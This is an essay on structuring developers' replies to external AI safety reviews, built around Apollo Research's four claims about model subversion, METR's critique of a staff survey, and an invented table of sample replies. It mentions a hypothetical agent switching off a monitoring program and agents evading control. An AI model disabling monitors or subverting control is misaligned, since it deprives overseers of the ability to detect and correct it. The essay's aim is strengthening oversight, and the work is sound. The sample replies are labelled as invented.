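An evasive reply is easier to spot when the reviewer has tested a specific claim. In September 2026, Apollo Research proposed organising embedded assessments around developers' safety claims, which reviewers would try to verify or falsify.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, where a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

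- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while working inside the company.
- The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

Suppose a developer claims that its model never attempted subversion, and Apollo then finds one log in which an agent switched off a monitoring program. If the developer replies only that it has strengthened its monitoring, it hasn't said whether it still believes its claim. It could withdraw the claim, narrow it to a particular model or period, or argue that the agent switched off the program by accident. If it does none of these, readers can see that it hasn't answered, even if they know nothing about monitoring.

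METR's reviews already work partly this way. In its updated review, METR picked out five claims that Anthropic's report had not singled out, and rated each one. METR agreed with the first claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, and with the overall conclusion about risk. But it was "uncertain" about the step between them, that the model's inability to automate research was enough to consider the risk low. A developer answering the review as a whole could stress the two agreements, but one required to answer claim by claim would have to defend the middle step or visibly leave it unanswered.

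The four claims also need different kinds of evidence. A single log can disprove the claim that a model never attempted subversion, but how much a year of clean logs supports it depends on how well the monitoring works. The claim about detection is easier to test, because reviewers can plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors catch. Reviewers won't be able to settle some claims yet. Apollo's reports on its pilot at OpenAI will include questions it couldn't assess, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes.

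A developer could still avoid scrutiny by making only modest claims, or by redefining "subversion" after an awkward finding. The developer and reviewers should therefore agree on the wording of each claim, and on what would count against it, before the reviewers see the evidence. Reviewers must also be able to report findings that fit none of the claims, since one purpose of putting them inside a company is to find problems that nobody thought to make a claim about.

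### The staff survey, answered twice

The key question in the survey that METR criticised in May was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The table uses three of METR's actual criticisms, with METR's own severity ratings. The replies are invented, including their figures, dates and job titles.

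| | Small sample | Coarse answers | Miscounted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's finding | "having only 16 responses makes it weaker as a source of information" | The lowest option "does not provide respondents with enough granularity" | One respondent "never directly answered the question" but Anthropic counted a "no" |
| METR's severity | Minor | Significant | Significant |
| **Hollow reply (invented)** | "We value our researchers' judgement and will seek wider participation where appropriate." | "We are always improving our survey methods." | "We have clarified how the report describes the survey." |
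| **Checkable reply (invented):** decision | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Reason | Only 19 staff had used the model for 20 hours or more, and METR also doubts the answers of people with little experience of a model | Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45% | We treated an answer to a different question as a "no" |
| Change | None to the sample; the next report will give respondents' hours of use | Before: lowest option "<50%". After: staff enter any percentage | Before: no participant thought the model met the threshold. After: 15 put the chance below 50%, and one gave no direct answer |
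| Evidence | METR may check the hours in our usage logs | We will publish the new questions and the full spread of answers | We show both sentences in a public list of corrections, and METR may read the messages |
| Person responsible | Head of capability testing | Head of capability testing | Editor of the risk report |
| Date | 31 August 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Same day as the review |
| Withheld | Names, for privacy | Names, for privacy | The respondent's messages, for privacy |

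Anthropic could have published the first two hollow replies without changing anything. The third is more misleading, because it would be true even if Anthropic had made exactly the correction METR wanted. Readers would learn that the wording was clearer without learning that it had been wrong. The mistake also matters more than a mistake about one answer in 16 normally would. Anthropic went back to all five people who had first given an answer other than "unlikely", and this respondent was one of them.

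The checkable refusal is probably the most useful of the invented replies. If the 16 people had been a random sample of a large staff and all had said no, as many as 17% of the staff might still have said yes if asked (at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.83^16 is about 0.05). But if only 19 people knew the model well and the survey reached 16 of them, it missed just three, and the refusal would be a good answer to the worry about sample size. METR could check the figure of 19 in the logs. If 60 people had used the model enough to know it well, the refusal would no longer answer that worry.

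It wouldn't address METR's separate doubt about how well people judge AI's effect on their own work, and METR could point that out in response.

The reply about coarse answers could also be more specific. Anthropic would let staff enter any percentage, but it hasn't said what it would do with the results. If it committed in advance to reconsidering its conclusion after any estimate above 10%, it couldn't later decide that 20% was reassuring.

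A developer could fill in every line badly, by naming "the safety team" as responsible and giving "ongoing" as the date. But a reader can spot a missing date in seconds, and needs some expertise to notice that a fluent paragraph has avoided the question.

### What a reply rule would cost

METR's original May review contained nine disagreements, five significant and four minor. If a full reply to each took four hours, Anthropic would need 36 hours. It could instead answer the minor ones with only a decision and a one-sentence reason. If those took 15 minutes each, the whole reply would take 21 hours. OpenAI could have given a one-sentence reason for each of the eight less urgent recommendations it turned down on gpt-oss.

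This lighter version would give developers a new reason to argue privately that a finding is minor. The reviewer should therefore publish its first and final ratings of each finding and explain any change. A minor finding that reappeared in the next review would need a full reply.

The work of replying will grow as developers take on more reviewers. Anthropic now works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations. Some reviewers will find the same problems, so Anthropic should be able to answer two of them with one entry in its list of replies. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company liaison to reduce the burden of hosting reviewers. The liaison could also keep the list up to date.

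Employing a liaison is a small expense for Anthropic, but at a company of ten it takes a tenth of the staff. A reply rule could let small developers answer in one sentence, except for findings that the reviewer rates significant or critical. This would be better than exempting developers below the revenue threshold that Illinois sets for its audits, because a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company that releases a model's weights can't take them back if a reviewer finds a serious problem a week later.

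Waiting for a developer's reply could do more harm than the paperwork of writing one. If METR found that agents were currently evading control, it should be free to publish a short warning at once rather than wait 30 days for a well-drafted reply, which could follow later. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered access to company boards, which would be useful when a public warning would help attackers find a weakness.

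A public list of decisions may also push developers to accept bad advice, because refusals look worse than acceptances. In the invented example, accepting the advice to enlarge the survey would have brought in people who barely knew the model. Kalkar and colleagues propose a right to dispute findings, which would help because it treats refusal as a legitimate response. Reviewers who are persuaded by a refusal could also write "reasonable refusal" in a rejoinder, and anyone who ranks developers should not count those refusals.

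### A study of whether it works

Researchers could measure the effect of publication by publishing only half of a review's recommendations. To test whether the nine-part reply adds anything, they would need to publish all the findings and vary only the kind of reply.

Before the review begins, the developer would give an independent researcher a sealed list of the safety work it had already planned, so that it couldn't count that work as a response to the review. The reviewer would then pair findings of similar severity and difficulty, and toss a coin to choose one from each pair. The developer would have to answer the chosen finding in the full format, with a deadline and a rejoinder, and could answer the other however it liked, or not at all.

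The outcome would be whether the problems had been fixed after six months. A second evaluator who hadn't read the replies would repeat the test behind each finding and record whether the problem remained. For criticisms of evidence, such as those about the survey, a reader who didn't know the group assignments would judge whether the next risk report supplied what was missing. Fixes on the sealed list wouldn't count. Both groups would face the same final check, so any difference would come from the reply and the exchange around it rather than from the threat of inspection.

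If developers fixed 40% of problems after an ordinary reply and 60% after a full one, a study would, by a standard calculation, need about 97 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At nine findings per review, the two groups together would require about 22 reviews, more than METR is likely to complete on one company in a year, so several developers and reviewers would have to pool their results. Kalkar and colleagues propose collecting anonymous information on recurring failures across evaluations, and whoever held that information could run the study.

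Staff who fixed one problem might fix a similar one in the other group at the same time, which would make the full reply look less effective than it was. A developer might also move engineers to the problems where it had made a public promise, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers should therefore compare the overall fix rate with the rate in the same developers' earlier reviews. If developers used to fix 50% of problems and now fixed 60% in one group and 40% in the other, the full replies would have changed which problems they fixed but not how many.
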